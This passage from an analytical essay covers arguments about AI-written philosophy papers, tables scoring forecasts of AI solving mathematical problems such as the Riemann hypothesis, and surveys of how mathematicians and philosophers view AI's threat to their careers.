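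This is a good reply to the claim that disagreement prevents progress, and Kaufman partly accepts it. In a later comment he said that philosophy makes progress, though not the kind many philosophers suppose. The reply is less convincing about AI because, although a program can generate combinations of views and objections without limit, somebody still has to judge which objections succeed. There are endless bad cases, and Putnam's super-Spartans are memorable because they are a good one.

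Kaufman's separate objection about feeling is that beauty, obligation and virtue all involve human responses, and he asks how software without any could help a philosopher understand them. Bentham's Bulldog answers that models learn many human intuitions from text, and that their output already reflects the view that pointless, intense pain is bad. Bentham's Bulldog also suggests that if a question did require consciousness, people could try to build conscious AI to work on it, though nobody is known to have the technology. For now, it matters more that the philosopher reading the model's output has feelings, even if the model has none. In the invented case of the forgotten promise, the philosopher could judge the model's distinction against his own sense of what people owe one another.

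Wallace asked whether the value of a philosophical book lies in the book or in how the author came to write it. His example was Dennett's *Elbow Room*, on free will, which most readers value without having met Dennett. If the value lies in the writing process, no AI system can supply it. If it lies in the book, it remains to be seen whether a system can write one as good, and Wallace guesses that none will soon. Mitchell-Yellin, another commenter, added that a work can be worth different things to its author and its readers. A philosopher may refuse to use AI because she wants to think the problem through herself, and a reader who does not care whether she did is not disagreeing with her.

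If a model had produced Gettier's counterexample, Gettier would have lost the experience of finding it, but other philosophers could still have discussed and tried to solve the same problem. His paper is short and tells readers almost nothing about him. Kaufman's argument has little force in a case like this. It is much stronger for Montaigne and Nietzsche, two of the writers he names, because their readers want to know how a particular person saw the world. Both kinds of writing count as philosophy, so neither Kaufman's view nor the view he attacks fits the whole subject.

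### The case for publishing excellent AI papers

Eva and colleagues avoid predicting what AI can do by making their claim conditional:

1. The main purpose of philosophy journals is to spread excellent philosophy.
2. How an author came to write a paper does not normally affect whether it is excellent.
3. So if an AI system can write an excellent paper, journals should strongly consider publishing it.

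They support the second step with the case of Bob, who wakes to find that he has written an excellent paper in his sleep. He explains this in his cover letter, which the editors read only after accepting the paper. The three philosophers suspect that most people would say the journal should publish the paper anyway.

They also use Gettier to answer the objection that language models are indifferent to truth. Suppose Gettier had written his paper only to get tenure and had not cared whether its conclusion was true. That might have been dishonest, but a journal that rejected the paper for this reason would have deprived philosophers of an important discovery. Editors do not ask authors about their motives, and readers can assess the argument from the text.

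Journals also help universities to identify talented philosophers, which is why *Philosophy & Public Affairs* banned AI-written papers after its experiment. Eva and colleagues treat this as a problem for hiring committees, since an editor would not reject or favour an undergraduate's excellent paper on learning that it would make her career. They expect universities to give more weight to teaching if AI systems crowd people out of the journals, and they think this might be an improvement. One of their reviewers pointed out that this would be less welcome to a philosopher whose main strength is research.

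To keep people involved, they propose that at least one human should sponsor each AI paper, check its citations and vouch for its quality. Journals could limit each philosopher to one such paper a year. Sponsorship would give readers somebody to hold responsible and protect editors from a flood of submissions. Schwitzgebel distrusts approval after the fact, so sponsorship would not satisfy him.

Their examples also assume that people can tell whether a paper is good. Bob's paper is excellent by stipulation, and the referees in the story judge it correctly. A real editor has only the submission and the referees' opinions. If Bob submitted a thousand papers a year, most of them plausible but wrong, the editor would have a good reason to care that he wrote them in his sleep.

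## What academics forecast, and how the forecasts turned out

Arguments about AI and philosophy rarely include dates, so it is hard to say what would count against them. Mathematicians have more often predicted when AI would reach a particular milestone, and the events of 2026 tested some of those forecasts. The exact wording of a forecast matters because an AI system could solve a Millennium problem without overtaking mathematicians at research. A forecast of the first event may therefore already have an outcome while a forecast of the second does not.

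### Gowers's golden age

In *Rough Structure and Classification*, an essay from 2000, Timothy Gowers asked whether mathematics would still exist in 2099. He thought computers would first take over the routine parts of research, giving mathematicians a short golden age in which they could concentrate on ideas. Later in the century, he expected machines to become so good at finding proofs that a mathematician's main skill would be knowing how to use the machines.

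Gowers's view was well known long before it looked plausible. In *The Politics of Timothy Gowers. 2*, a hostile pseudonymous blogger, owl-sowa (2012), accused him of advocating "the elimination of mathematics as a significant human activity". The blogger mistook a forecast for a wish, but the post confirms that Gowers had taken this position at least 14 years before the results of 2026.

The forecast is too vague to score strictly, because a transformation in 2030 would fit it as well as one in 2090. The order of events looks right so far. Mathematicians disagree about which stage they have reached. Kontorovich hopes for a golden age, while the Fields medallists warn in their letter that AI companies are already harming the subject.

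### Interviews with four mathematicians

Around late 2024, Epoch AI interviewed Gowers, Tao, Richard Borcherds (another Fields medallist) and Evan Chen, an expert on the International Mathematical Olympiad. All four thought that AI could in principle automate mathematical research completely. Gowers said that AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that had just done well on Olympiad problems, was far better than he had thought possible at the time.

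Borcherds gave the clearest date. He expected AI to overtake humans at research in "about ten years or so", which means around 2034. He ruled out the next year and thought it almost certain within a century. Tao, asked about the next three or four years, did not expect AI to do mathematical research unassisted in that time, because people would first need a lot of experience working with it. He agreed that full automation might be possible within a decade if somebody paid for the equivalent of the Manhattan Project.

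Tao's deadline falls in 2027 or 2028. The unit-distance proof had already shown his forecast to be wrong by May 2026 if solving an open problem that a person has posed counts as doing research unassisted. He may still be right if unassisted research means the whole job, including choosing the questions and explaining the answers. Borcherds's forecast has the same ambiguity and a later deadline.

Tao thought that within about five years a mathematician could explain a proof to an AI system, which would help formalise it. This took less than two years. Chen expected language models to be "really, really good" at generating new conjectures because they can connect distant parts of the literature, but there is little evidence of this yet. The interviewees mostly pictured AI as an assistant that would check proofs, suggest conjectures and help people enter new fields, and they expected difficult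 proofs to come later. Instead, AI systems produced difficult proofs in 2026, before they had shown any comparable ability to generate conjectures.

The interviewees named real obstacles. Tao pointed out that some research topics have only a dozen relevant papers to learn from, and that models were bad at adjusting their strategy after a failed attempt. The interviewees suggested recording how mathematicians correct their mistakes, or generating training data with proof checkers. Epoch AI added a possibility none of them had mentioned, using reinforcement learning to improve a model's chains of reasoning, as OpenAI had done with o1. Developers later used this method heavily, and it probably explains much of why progress was faster than the four expected.

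Borcherds had warned against assuming that there was a wall. He remembered strong chess players who said that computers would soon stop improving because they would never understand some things about chess. In Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems* (December 2025), Kevin Buzzard said that computers had beaten Garry Kasparov at chess but had yet to prove a theorem that no human could prove. Nine months later, after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Tristan Buckmaster wrote, "This is a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment" (quoted in De Toffoli and Duede 2026, *After Math*). Buzzard's description of the present was reasonable when he gave it, but it was a poor guide to the following year.

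### Tao on mass sweeps and on the Riemann hypothesis

Tao told Live Science that "in the next few years" AI systems would "sweep through the literature at the scale of thousands" of conjectures. He hesitated over the number, mentioning both hundreds and tens of thousands, but expected thousands to be solved suddenly, including a few high-profile ones.

OpenAI's October release came ten months later. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, and OpenAI claimed 372 solutions. The blogger thezvi (2026) adds in *New Math from OpenAI* that most attempts used a single prompt and that the solutions covered 90 of the top 500 problems in one ranking. Tao was right about the scale of the sweep and the high-profile results. The solutions number in the hundreds rather than the thousands, and nobody has confirmed most of them. But he had allowed a few years, so his forecast can still come true in full.

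He did much worse on a single problem. In October 2026 he guessed that the Riemann hypothesis would stay unsolved until about 2050, though accounts of what he said differ. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* reports that he expected no solution before 2050, while Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that he thought people and AI might solve it by then. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, thezvi quotes him as saying that it needs "something beyond current AI… maybe 2050". A proof came 35 days later, much sooner than he expected by any of these accounts.

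When Tao made his forecast, OpenAI's October release, with its large advance towards the hypothesis, was already public. He correctly pictured people and AI working together on the proof. It is less clear whether he was right that a proof would need new mathematics, because few people can yet explain how this one works. The New Indian Express quotes his reaction: "We've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did."

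The first forecast held up better because a sweep of thousands of problems succeeds if some of them happen to be within reach, and nobody has to know which. When a particular conjecture is proved, by contrast, depends on whether a workable approach exists and whether somebody tries it. Alpöge started from a 1969 method that nobody had known could be extended in this way.

### Litt's two bets

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, has recorded his changes of mind more openly than most. In March 2025 he made a bet with Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Mechanize, a company that builds environments for training AI. Litt described it in February 2026 in *Mathematics in the Library of Babel*, an essay on his own website, and Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) reproduces the passage. Besiroglu wins if, by 2030, AI tools can produce papers that meet three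 conditions:

- the tools produce them autonomously;
- Litt judges them comparable to the best few papers published in 2025;
- they cost about as much as human experts would.

Litt gave odds of 3 to 1, so he stood to lose three dollars for every dollar he could win. The bet made sense for him only if he thought his chance of winning was above 75%. Eleven months later he wrote, "I now expect to lose this bet."

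Litt's other statements from this period show how quickly his view changed. In July 2025, after AI systems had reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad, he asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon and answered "Obviously not" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He pointed out that Olympiad contestants spend about an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years. He allowed that developers might soon overcome the obstacles, or might already have done so. In January 2026, he still said on an Epoch AI podcast that the hardest problems AI could solve were at about contest level, according to The Algorithmic Bridge (2026).

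The first round of First Proof followed in February and prompted his essay. In May he called the unit-distance proof "the unique interesting result produced autonomously by AI so far" (the comment appears in The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?*). So he already expected to lose the bet about three months before he saw an autonomous result he found properly interesting.

The bet is still open, and the most famous results since then do not clearly settle it. The Navier–Stokes result cost far more than human experts usually do, and the Riemann proof was not autonomous. The unit-distance proof and OpenAI's ten August results are better candidates for settling it. The August results were cheap if failed attempts are excluded, but OpenAI has not disclosed what those attempts cost.

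The outcome of the bet depends largely on what Litt thinks makes a paper one of the year's best. In a September interview (Li and Litt 2026, *Daniel Litt*), he argues that models still struggle with intuition, theory-building and finding the right questions. If the best papers of 2025 stood out because they introduced new theory, an AI system could solve several more famous problems without Besiroglu winning the bet.

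Litt has already lost a simpler bet. On 21 December 2024 Matt Schwartz bet that somebody would prove the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026, and Schwartz won $200. thezvi implies that Litt took the other side at even odds, which were very generous to Litt by the standards of the time. Litt came within six weeks of winning. In early 2026 he said he did not expect to be useless in five years, and expected to be doing the best work of his life with AI tools.

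### What AI researchers expected

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has surveyed AI researchers several times. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the largest of these surveys, conducted in autumn 2023 with 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Most were therefore experts on AI, not mathematics.

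Each respondent estimated when AI would be able to do a few tasks drawn at random from a list of 39. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could take a year or less to build a system that did it, even if none chose to. Some respondents gave the years by which the chance of feasibility would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Others gave the chance of feasibility by certain fixed years, a format that tends to produce later dates. The organisers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves.

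Two of the tasks concerned mathematical research, and they had the latest forecast dates on the list. The combined forecast gave AI an even chance of proving theorems publishable in top journals within about 22 years, by around 2045, and of solving a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within about 27 years, by around 2050.

The second forecast was far too late if either the Navier–Stokes or the Riemann proof counts. The first is harder to score because the task was to prove publishable theorems routinely and autonomously, and also to come up with them. AI systems have now proved many statements that journals would probably want to publish, but people chose nearly all of them. Respondents expected publishable theorems to come before Millennium problems, but the order may turn out to be the reverse because the first task was worded so demandingly.

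### Panels and markets

How long past conjectures stayed open gives a rough starting point for forecasts of this kind. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* found that, in a sample of conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, about half were still unsolved after 100 years. At that rate, a given conjecture has about a 12% chance of being solved in the next 19 years. People remember some conjectures because they went unsolved for so long, so the figure may make problems look harder than they were.

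The combined predictions of users on Metaculus, a forecasting website, pointed to much faster progress than this. The site has posted more than one question about the Riemann hypothesis.

| Date | Median forecast for a solution of the Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | April 2044 |
| November 2025 (a different question) | December 2059 |
| July 2026 | 2040s |
| November 2026, days before the proof | 2035 |

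The first figure comes from *When will the Twin Prime Conjecture be resolved?* (casens, 2021), which had 65 forecasters. It implies a 50% chance of a resolution within 19 years, about four times the chance that the history of conjectures suggests. Metaculus users had therefore allowed for AI, or had some other reason to be optimistic, but they were not nearly optimistic enough. The 2059 figure comes from a question with only 21 forecasters. The 15-year gap between two questions about the same event suggests that neither date was very firm. thezvi points out that many users do not update their predictions, so even the median of 2035 probably lagged behind what people believed in November 2026.

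In November 2025 Metaculus users also expected the next Millennium problem to be solved in September 2031. They expected an AI system working independently to solve one and have the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal in June 2035. A proof that mathematicians accept could settle the first question, but the Riemann proof does not meet the conditions of the second, because Alpöge steered the work and no journal has published it. The Clay Institute's website still listed the hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk.

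The Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments, whether another Millennium problem would be solved in the rest of 2026. They gave it a 10% chance, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. At the historical rate, the chance of solving at least one of the six problems open at the start of 2026 would have been about 4% over a full year, so the superforecasters were already expecting faster progress than usual. One result can't show that their forecast was a mistake, because an event with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten.

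A small play-money market, Mantic's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?*, was closer. In early 2026 it gave about a 25% chance of a proof, mostly for one produced by people and AI together. The market required peer review and journal publication, so it remains undecided. Claude did badly. When asked for the chance of a proof within about 40 days, it gave 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated.

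### Few dated forecasts about philosophy

Hardly anyone has made a dated forecast about AI in philosophy. The AI Impacts list includes a best-selling novel, a hit song and a school history essay, but nothing philosophical. Clay and Ontiveros come closest among philosophers, with their ten-year forecast for research tools. The prediction market on encyclopedia-worthy philosophy had a deadline of 2026, but its test was too small to show much. Strohmaier and Wallace also made predictions, but neither gave a year.

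One reason is that philosophers have no obvious event to forecast. A mathematician can predict that the Riemann hypothesis will be settled by 2035, and almost everyone will agree on whether it was. A comparable forecast in philosophy would have to specify who judges the work and how. One such forecast would be that by 2030 at least 20 specialists will have published replies to an argument that an AI system produced without a human supplying the thesis. As a result, philosophers' expectations are largely untested, and their record can't be called better or worse than that of mathematicians.

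### The forecasts compared

The outcomes below are those known in early December 2026.

| Forecaster | Date | Event | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowers | 2000 | machines transform mathematics after a short golden age | by 2099 | unresolved; consistent so far |
| AI researchers | 2023 | AI routinely finds and proves theorems fit for top journals | about 2045 | unresolved |
| AI researchers | 2023 | AI solves a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium problem | about 2050 | far too late if a 2026 proof counts |
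| Clay and Ontiveros | 2023 | tools that recommend, summarise and relate ideas are useful to philosophers | within a decade | unresolved; some philosophers use such tools |
| Borcherds | about late 2024 | AI overtakes humans at research | about 2034 | unresolved |
| Tao | about late 2024 | AI does research unassisted | not within three or four years | unresolved; wrong if solving a posed problem is enough |
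| Schwartz | December 2024 | proof of the Riemann hypothesis | by the end of 2026 | correct |
| Litt | March 2025 | AI autonomously writes papers as good as the year's best, at human cost | not by 2030, at 3 to 1 | unresolved; Litt expects to lose |
| Metaculus users | July 2025 | Riemann hypothesis resolved | April 2044 | too late; Lean proof certified in November 2026 |
| Metaculus users | November 2025 | next Millennium problem solved | September 2031 | too late if a 2026 proof counts |
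| Metaculus users | November 2025 | AI solves one independently and a journal publishes the proof | June 2035 | unresolved |
| Tao | December 2025 | AI sweeps through thousands of conjectures | next few years | 372 solutions claimed in October 2026; most unconfirmed |
| Superforecasters | 2026 | another Millennium problem solved | 10% by the end of 2026 | Lean proof of Riemann certified; not yet recognised by Clay |
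| Tao | October 2026 | proof of the Riemann hypothesis | "maybe 2050" | too late |

### Whether the errors ran one way

For every clear error in the table, the forecast date was too late. AI had already solved easier problems sooner than expected. Few mathematicians had expected it to do so well at the Olympiad so soon, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

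But the table exaggerates the pattern because most of the deadlines are still in the future. If an event happens in 2026, we know immediately that a forecast of 2044 was too pessimistic. A forecast that AI will build an important theory by 2029 could be far too optimistic, but nobody can show that until 2029. Over a longer period, forecasts have been wrong in both directions. In *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem within ten years, which was too optimistic by decades.

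People also choose which predictions to remember. Häggström (2026) reports in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that within two days of the Riemann announcement, somebody had made an AI-generated picture mocking Tao's 2050 forecast. Tao's forecast about mass sweeps was more accurate, but it is harder to mock. Häggström also recalls that in 2024 the AI critic Gary Marcus accused an OpenAI employee of misleading the public by suggesting that AI might solve the hypothesis. Andrew Sutherland said in the same year that if an AI could prove it, "mathematicians having jobs will be the least of our problems". Two years later he was one of the people checking the proof. His remark was memorable, but it had no date and was about an AI that could prove the hypothesis by itself.

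Successful predictions need the same caution. In July 2026 a social-media user called Myk wrote a story in which the hypothesis is settled on 21 November 2026, which turned out to be the day the Lean community certified the proof. The story was plainly not a careful forecast, because it also has Gödel's theorem being refuted in February 2027, which is impossible for a proved result. With enough people posting dates, somebody was likely to name the correct one.

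Surveys and standing questions are better evidence because the organisers set the questions before anyone knew the answers. The dates forecast in the AI Impacts survey and on Metaculus were also too late, so selection does not explain the whole pattern. But the errors were not independent, because the forecasters read the same news and talked to one another, and the same few months of progress surprised all of them.

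Academics also lacked information that the companies had. Unreleased models produced the unit-distance proof, the August results, the Navier–Stokes proof, the October release and the Riemann proof, while academics could judge only from the models they could use. After the August results, Noam Brown of OpenAI wrote that the company had tried other major problems without success, adding, "Sadly no Millennium Prize problems (yet)" (thezvi, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof five weeks later.

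After underestimating AI, forecasters may now be overestimating it. The P versus NP problem asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. In the week after the Riemann proof, traders on real-money prediction markets raised the chance that somebody would settle it before 2028 from 5% to more than 50%. With 37 days left in 2026, they put the chance of a verified answer by the end of the year at 16%. thezvi, who generally expects rapid progress in AI, thought 5% had been too low but called the jump an overreaction.

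## Why fields disagree about whether their work is at risk

A forecast of what AI will be able to do doesn't show how it would affect the people in a field. In the autumn of 2026, many young mathematicians feared for their careers. Particle physicists had earlier described AI as a clear benefit to their work, and philosophers disagreed about whether it threatened them.

### What surveys have measured

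The most detailed survey of mathematicians covers only those at the start of their careers. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 people between 17 September and 8 October 2026. About 85% were graduate students and the rest were postdoctoral researchers. They came from nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States.

One question asked whether the probability of their continuing in academic mathematics had gone up or down "over the last couple of months". It had gone down for 69.9% of those who answered and up for only 9%, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *New Survey*. Aaj Tak's *क्या भविष्य में खत्म हो जाएगी गणितज्ञों की नौकरी?* gives more of the results:

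| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| AI will make a tenure-track job harder to get | 76.3% |
| AI has made me less motivated to do research | 76.5% |
| I don't enjoy using AI for research (asked of those who use it) | 54.8% |
| I worry that funding will move from universities to AI companies | 69% |
| I worry whether mathematics will be a rewarding career in ten years | 59% |

These figures probably overstate the gloom somewhat. The organisers spread the survey through email lists and word of mouth, so nobody can calculate a response rate, and worried people had more reason to reply. The survey also opened nine days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, although almost everyone had answered before the October release. The question about continuing in mathematics counts a student whose chance of continuing fell from 90% to 85% the same as one whose chance fell from 90% to 10%. Brandenberger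 and her colleagues call the survey an informal temperature check.

Surveys in other fields mostly ask how much people use AI. In the *2026 AI Survey* (2026) from APPAM, an American association for public-policy research, nearly two-thirds of the 322 people who responded in April and May used general-purpose assistants at least weekly. *Taking a Pulse on How Generative AI is Reshaping the Software Engineering* (2026) found that nearly three-quarters of 457 software engineering researchers used generative AI for research. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (2025) compared disciplines and found that, among 760 scientists who write code, those in computing used AI for coding most often.

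People can use AI heavily without feeling safe. One young mathematician told Brandenberger and colleagues that they would prefer never to use AI but felt pressure to keep up with peers who did.

No comparable survey of philosophers seems to exist. The two interview studies of how philosophers view AI had 21 and 16 participants and focused mainly on what the systems could do. None of the surveys described here had respondents compare the risk to their own field with the risk to others. The only evidence on that comparison comes from interviews, blogs and panel discussions, which show the range of views but not how common each one is.

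### What mathematicians expect

Jacob Tsimerman has one of the bleakest views of the profession's future. He won a Fields Medal in July 2026 and announced at the press conference that he was joining OpenAI's safety team. In Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, he predicts that AI will "very shortly" become "robustly superhuman at what professional mathematicians currently do". He doubts that the profession will exist in its present form.

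In early August, about 40 people met at OpenAI's offices to discuss the future of mathematics, and Daniel Litt gave a talk called "The End of Mathematics". According to The Washington Post's *This may be the first academic profession to see its work taken*, his worst case, which he considers unlikely, was that AI would produce so much advanced research that there would be little reason to keep human experts, and their expertise would be "totally lost".

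Others expect the profession to survive in a different form. David Bessis, a mathematician and author, is sure the old way of doing mathematics won't last, but thinks people will still want to understand the subject. At the same meeting, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI suggested that mathematics could become like software engineering, with hundreds of people working on one problem, or like physics, with AI models serving as the particle accelerators. He suggested it could also resemble museum curation, with AI making the discoveries and people choosing among them. Avigad (2026), who directs an American institute for computer-aided reasoning, urges mathematicians to keep up with the technology so that they can respond to the disruption.

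Yu Deng of the University of Chicago, who won a Fields Medal at the same congress as Tsimerman, expects AI to help mathematicians rather than replace them. He says people will supply new theories and frameworks while AI does the technical details, and that mathematicians will "redefine what are technical details" as AI improves.

Jordan Ellenberg, another mathematician, made this argument in a 2014 book. Computers had already taken over calculations that once counted as research, and mathematicians had moved on to other problems. This is a fair account of the past, but it will hold in the future only if there is always something left that people do better. Ellenberg made an exception for machines that completely surpass human mental powers, and Tsimerman expects machines to come close to that within mathematics.

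### What philosophers expect

In *AI in the philosophy job market*, cslassiter (2026) reports that some unnamed friends and colleagues see "the beginning of the end". They fear that inquiry into human history and values will slowly disappear because people can get answers faster from AI, though they don't expect AI to take philosophers' jobs directly. Other friends are optimistic about the humanities because researchers can now build digital tools that they once had to wait for specialists to make.

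Among philosophers, David Strohmaier expects AI to drive much of the field's research, and Graham Clay is building a system meant to do philosophy better than people can. Stephen Butterfill's more modest *AI in Philosophy Research* (2026) is a ten-minute guide for his colleagues at Warwick to what is "easily possible". Kaufman thinks AI cannot supply what makes philosophy valuable, but he has noticed that many of his colleagues sympathise with those who use it in research.

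Arguments about particular tools can also reflect broader concerns. Daily Nous reports that ChatGPT failed to predict how philosophers would react to the literature tool PhilLit, then suggested that many had treated it as a proxy for anxieties about academic identity and the meaning of intellectual life. The comments fit that explanation, but it came from the same system whose prediction had just failed.

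The job market has so far moved in philosophers' favour in one respect. cslassiter searched the main English-language listing of philosophy jobs and found that the share of adverts mentioning AI rose from about 1% in 2013 to 16% in 2025. The search missed some relevant adverts and probably included others that merely contained a matching keyword. cslassiter estimates the resulting uncertainty at 10–15% in any year, so the true figure for 2025 may be anywhere from about 14% to 18%. Most of the jobs were junior. AI companies are hiring philosophers too, and Philosophy Now's *August/September 2026* (2026) calls this a "jobs bonanza". But these jobs are for people who study AI or advise on it, so they offer little reassurance to philosophers who specialise in other subjects, such as ancient ethics.

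### AI researchers on their own occupation

AI researchers are the only group repeatedly surveyed about both their own occupation and others. The AI Impacts surveys count an occupation as fully automatable when machines could do it better and more cheaply than human workers. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the 774 people who received this version of the question in 2023 first gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to become fully automatable, and finally gave a date for all occupations.

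Other respondents gave a date by which machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The table gives the dates at which the combined forecasts reached a 50% chance.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2138 | 77 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the first of these surveys, which had 352 respondents, or 21% of those invited. The latest took place in December 2024, but its results did not appear until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that 10% of the nearly 20,000 people invited replied, and that the analysis covers 1,580 of those who did. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because the organisers drew their sample from conferences where these companies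 now publish less.

The gaps are odd because an occupation is made up of tasks. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply, they could do every occupation too, so the date forecast for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. The organisers are not sure why it is so much later. People who have just pictured a surgeon or a colleague at work may think of difficulties that they overlook when asked about "every task". Expert forecasts move by more than half a century when the wording changes. A mathematician who says that AI will soon do "what mathematicians do" and a philosopher who says it will not replace philosophers may therefore disagree less than they seem to.

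The occupation question also can't show whether AI researchers overestimate how hard their own work is to automate. If they expected it to be automated later than truck driving, the reason could be vanity, or research could actually be harder to automate. Forecasts about AI research from truck drivers and surgeons would help, but the surveys went only to AI researchers.

### Tasks, jobs, training and worth

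People who say a field is at risk can mean that AI will take over its research tasks, that there will be fewer jobs, that students will not learn the skills, or that the work will no longer be worth doing. For example, a letter in Computational Complexity's *The Future of Mathematics and Mathematicians* (2026) comes from an aspiring researcher who accepts that AI will not take away the pleasure of understanding but still fears becoming useless.

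These risks need not rise together. AI could take over many tasks while the number of jobs grew, and one of the young mathematicians thought it equally plausible that the field would need more people to keep up with AI. Jobs could also disappear before AI was good enough to replace anyone. Another respondent imagined an administrator choosing between $2,000 of computing for a professor and $40,000 a year for a postdoctoral researcher, while AI companies insisted that the computing was just as good. Two people pointed Understanding AI to a White House report that argues for moving resources away from "legacy" research institutions and uses AI in mathematics as a case study.

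Training is at risk even if senior mathematicians keep their jobs. One respondent's first paper began when an older student needed someone to do simple but tedious calculations. An AI system could now do them easily, but the respondent learned a great deal from the project and gained a mentor. Supervisors could still give such problems to students, just as teachers set exercises with known answers. But a student might not be able to publish the solution, and hiring committees look for publications. The software engineering researchers similarly worried that beginners will rely on AI before they can judge its output.

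The risk to the work's worth is the most personal. Some respondents would rather leave mathematics than practise it with AI doing most of the work. Another did not mind AI making the discoveries, because they cared more about learning the answers than about finding them personally.

| At risk | In mathematics | In philosophy |
|---|---|---|
| Research tasks | AI has solved famous problems; some students avoid well-known conjectures | Claude wrote most of a published article, but a philosopher supplied the thesis |
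| Jobs | most young mathematicians surveyed expect tenure-track jobs to be harder to get | more adverts mention AI; little is known about other specialisms |
| Training | AI can solve many problems suited to beginners | AI-written papers make it harder for journals to identify talent |
| Worth | 59% of those surveyed worry about a rewarding career | Kaufman thinks AI cannot replace individual voices and discussion |

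Much of the apparent conflict between Deng and the young mathematicians arises because Deng was talking about research tasks and the joy of the subject, and he already has a permanent position. Avigad observes that early-career mathematicians are generally more anxious because they are less established. One respondent complained that the people who talk about humans moving on to explaining AI proofs mostly have tenure, and doubted that anyone would pay for such work on a large scale.

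### How easily people can check the work

Even people who have the same risk in mind can disagree about how large it is. One explanation is that AI progresses fastest where a program or a quick test can check its output. If so, mathematicians should be more worried than philosophers or physicists who depend on experiments.

A meeting of prize-winning and young researchers in Heidelberg, held before the results of 2026, fits this pattern. Musser reports in *When AI Can Do It All, What Will Be Left* that the mathematics panel felt both delight and dread, and that one member predicted mathematicians would become "priests to oracles". The physics panel was untroubled. Kyle Cranmer, a particle physicist, pointed out that experiments can take 10 or 20 years to plan and carry out. Faster reasoning does little to shorten that. He saw no sign that AI was taking people's jobs, and said it had brought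 new investment into his field.

Theoretical physics is a better test because it is closer to mathematics. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) argues that AI is especially useful in both fields because researchers can check its output against proofs, working code or conservation laws. It also found that listings of mathematics preprints rose by 33.5% in a year, to 47,127 through August 2026, compared with 16.5% for physics as a whole. This suggests that AI has changed mathematics more, but the physics figure combines theoretical and experimental work, and a rise in papers measures output rather than risk. If ease of checking is the main cause, an inexpensive survey should find theoretical physicists about as worried as mathematicians, and experimental physicists in the same departments much less worried.

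Ease of checking can't explain disagreements within a field, however. Deng and Tsimerman both prove theorems, and the same software could check their work.

### What members think their field is for

Someone who values mathematics for the answers may welcome an AI system that supplies them, but someone who values finding the answers will miss doing so even if the system explains everything perfectly. Litt argues for optimism by imagining a library that contains a proof of every theorem and has guides who can find and explain any of them. He thinks a mathematician there would be "unbelievably excited" and would start asking questions at once. Collas, who regards proofs as only a residue of the work, similarly considers the current anxiety legitimate but "attached to the wrong loss".

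Thurston argued in 1994 that mathematicians were looking for ways to help people understand mathematics, long before AI threatened their work. The idea therefore did not begin as a defence against AI, although more people may have adopted it as one since AI began to prove theorems.

This explanation works best for disagreements about whether the work is worth doing, and worst for disagreements about jobs. A student in Litt's library would still need somebody to pay her to be there. One survey respondent loved learning new mathematics but expected AI to reduce human understanding in the long run, because there would be less funding for people to study. To test the explanation, surveyors could ask people why they do mathematics and then ask about each of the four risks separately. Brandenberger and colleagues asked respondents what they liked most about mathematics, and whether they would still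 want a career in it if explaining and digesting proofs became the main creative task. Comparing each person's answers to those two questions would be a good start.

### Experience with the strongest models

Some people may be less worried because they have only tried weak models, or last tried strong ones some time ago. One of the young mathematicians tried a model on a small lemma and got a faulty proof, with a claim that the result was well known but no reference. The respondent called the attempt a complete waste of time and money. Another found AI at least as helpful as their supervisor. Money could explain part of the difference. Of the respondents who had subscriptions and said how they paid for them, 62% paid at least partly with their own money.

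But better models do not always make people more afraid. Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student at Brandeis, pays $200 a month for OpenAI's Codex and uses it to search the literature, fill gaps in proofs and review drafts. He told Understanding AI that he first works out what a project is about and which methods to use, and that he feels more focused and motivated as a result. One respondent, also a heavy user, said AI had sped up their work and left more time for the big picture, but expected it to overtake them there too within about a year.

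The two users disagree about where the technology is going, which experience with a current model can't settle. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI says mathematicians often comment on AI's current capabilities without trying to work out where they are heading. The Decoder made this kind of mistake in August 2026, when it wrote that the remaining Millennium problems were as far out of reach for AI as for humans. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof the following month. Burnham also thinks the evidence so far is consistent with AI either becoming capable of new theory or hitting a ceiling before then, so someone who expects a ceiling is not necessarily out of date.

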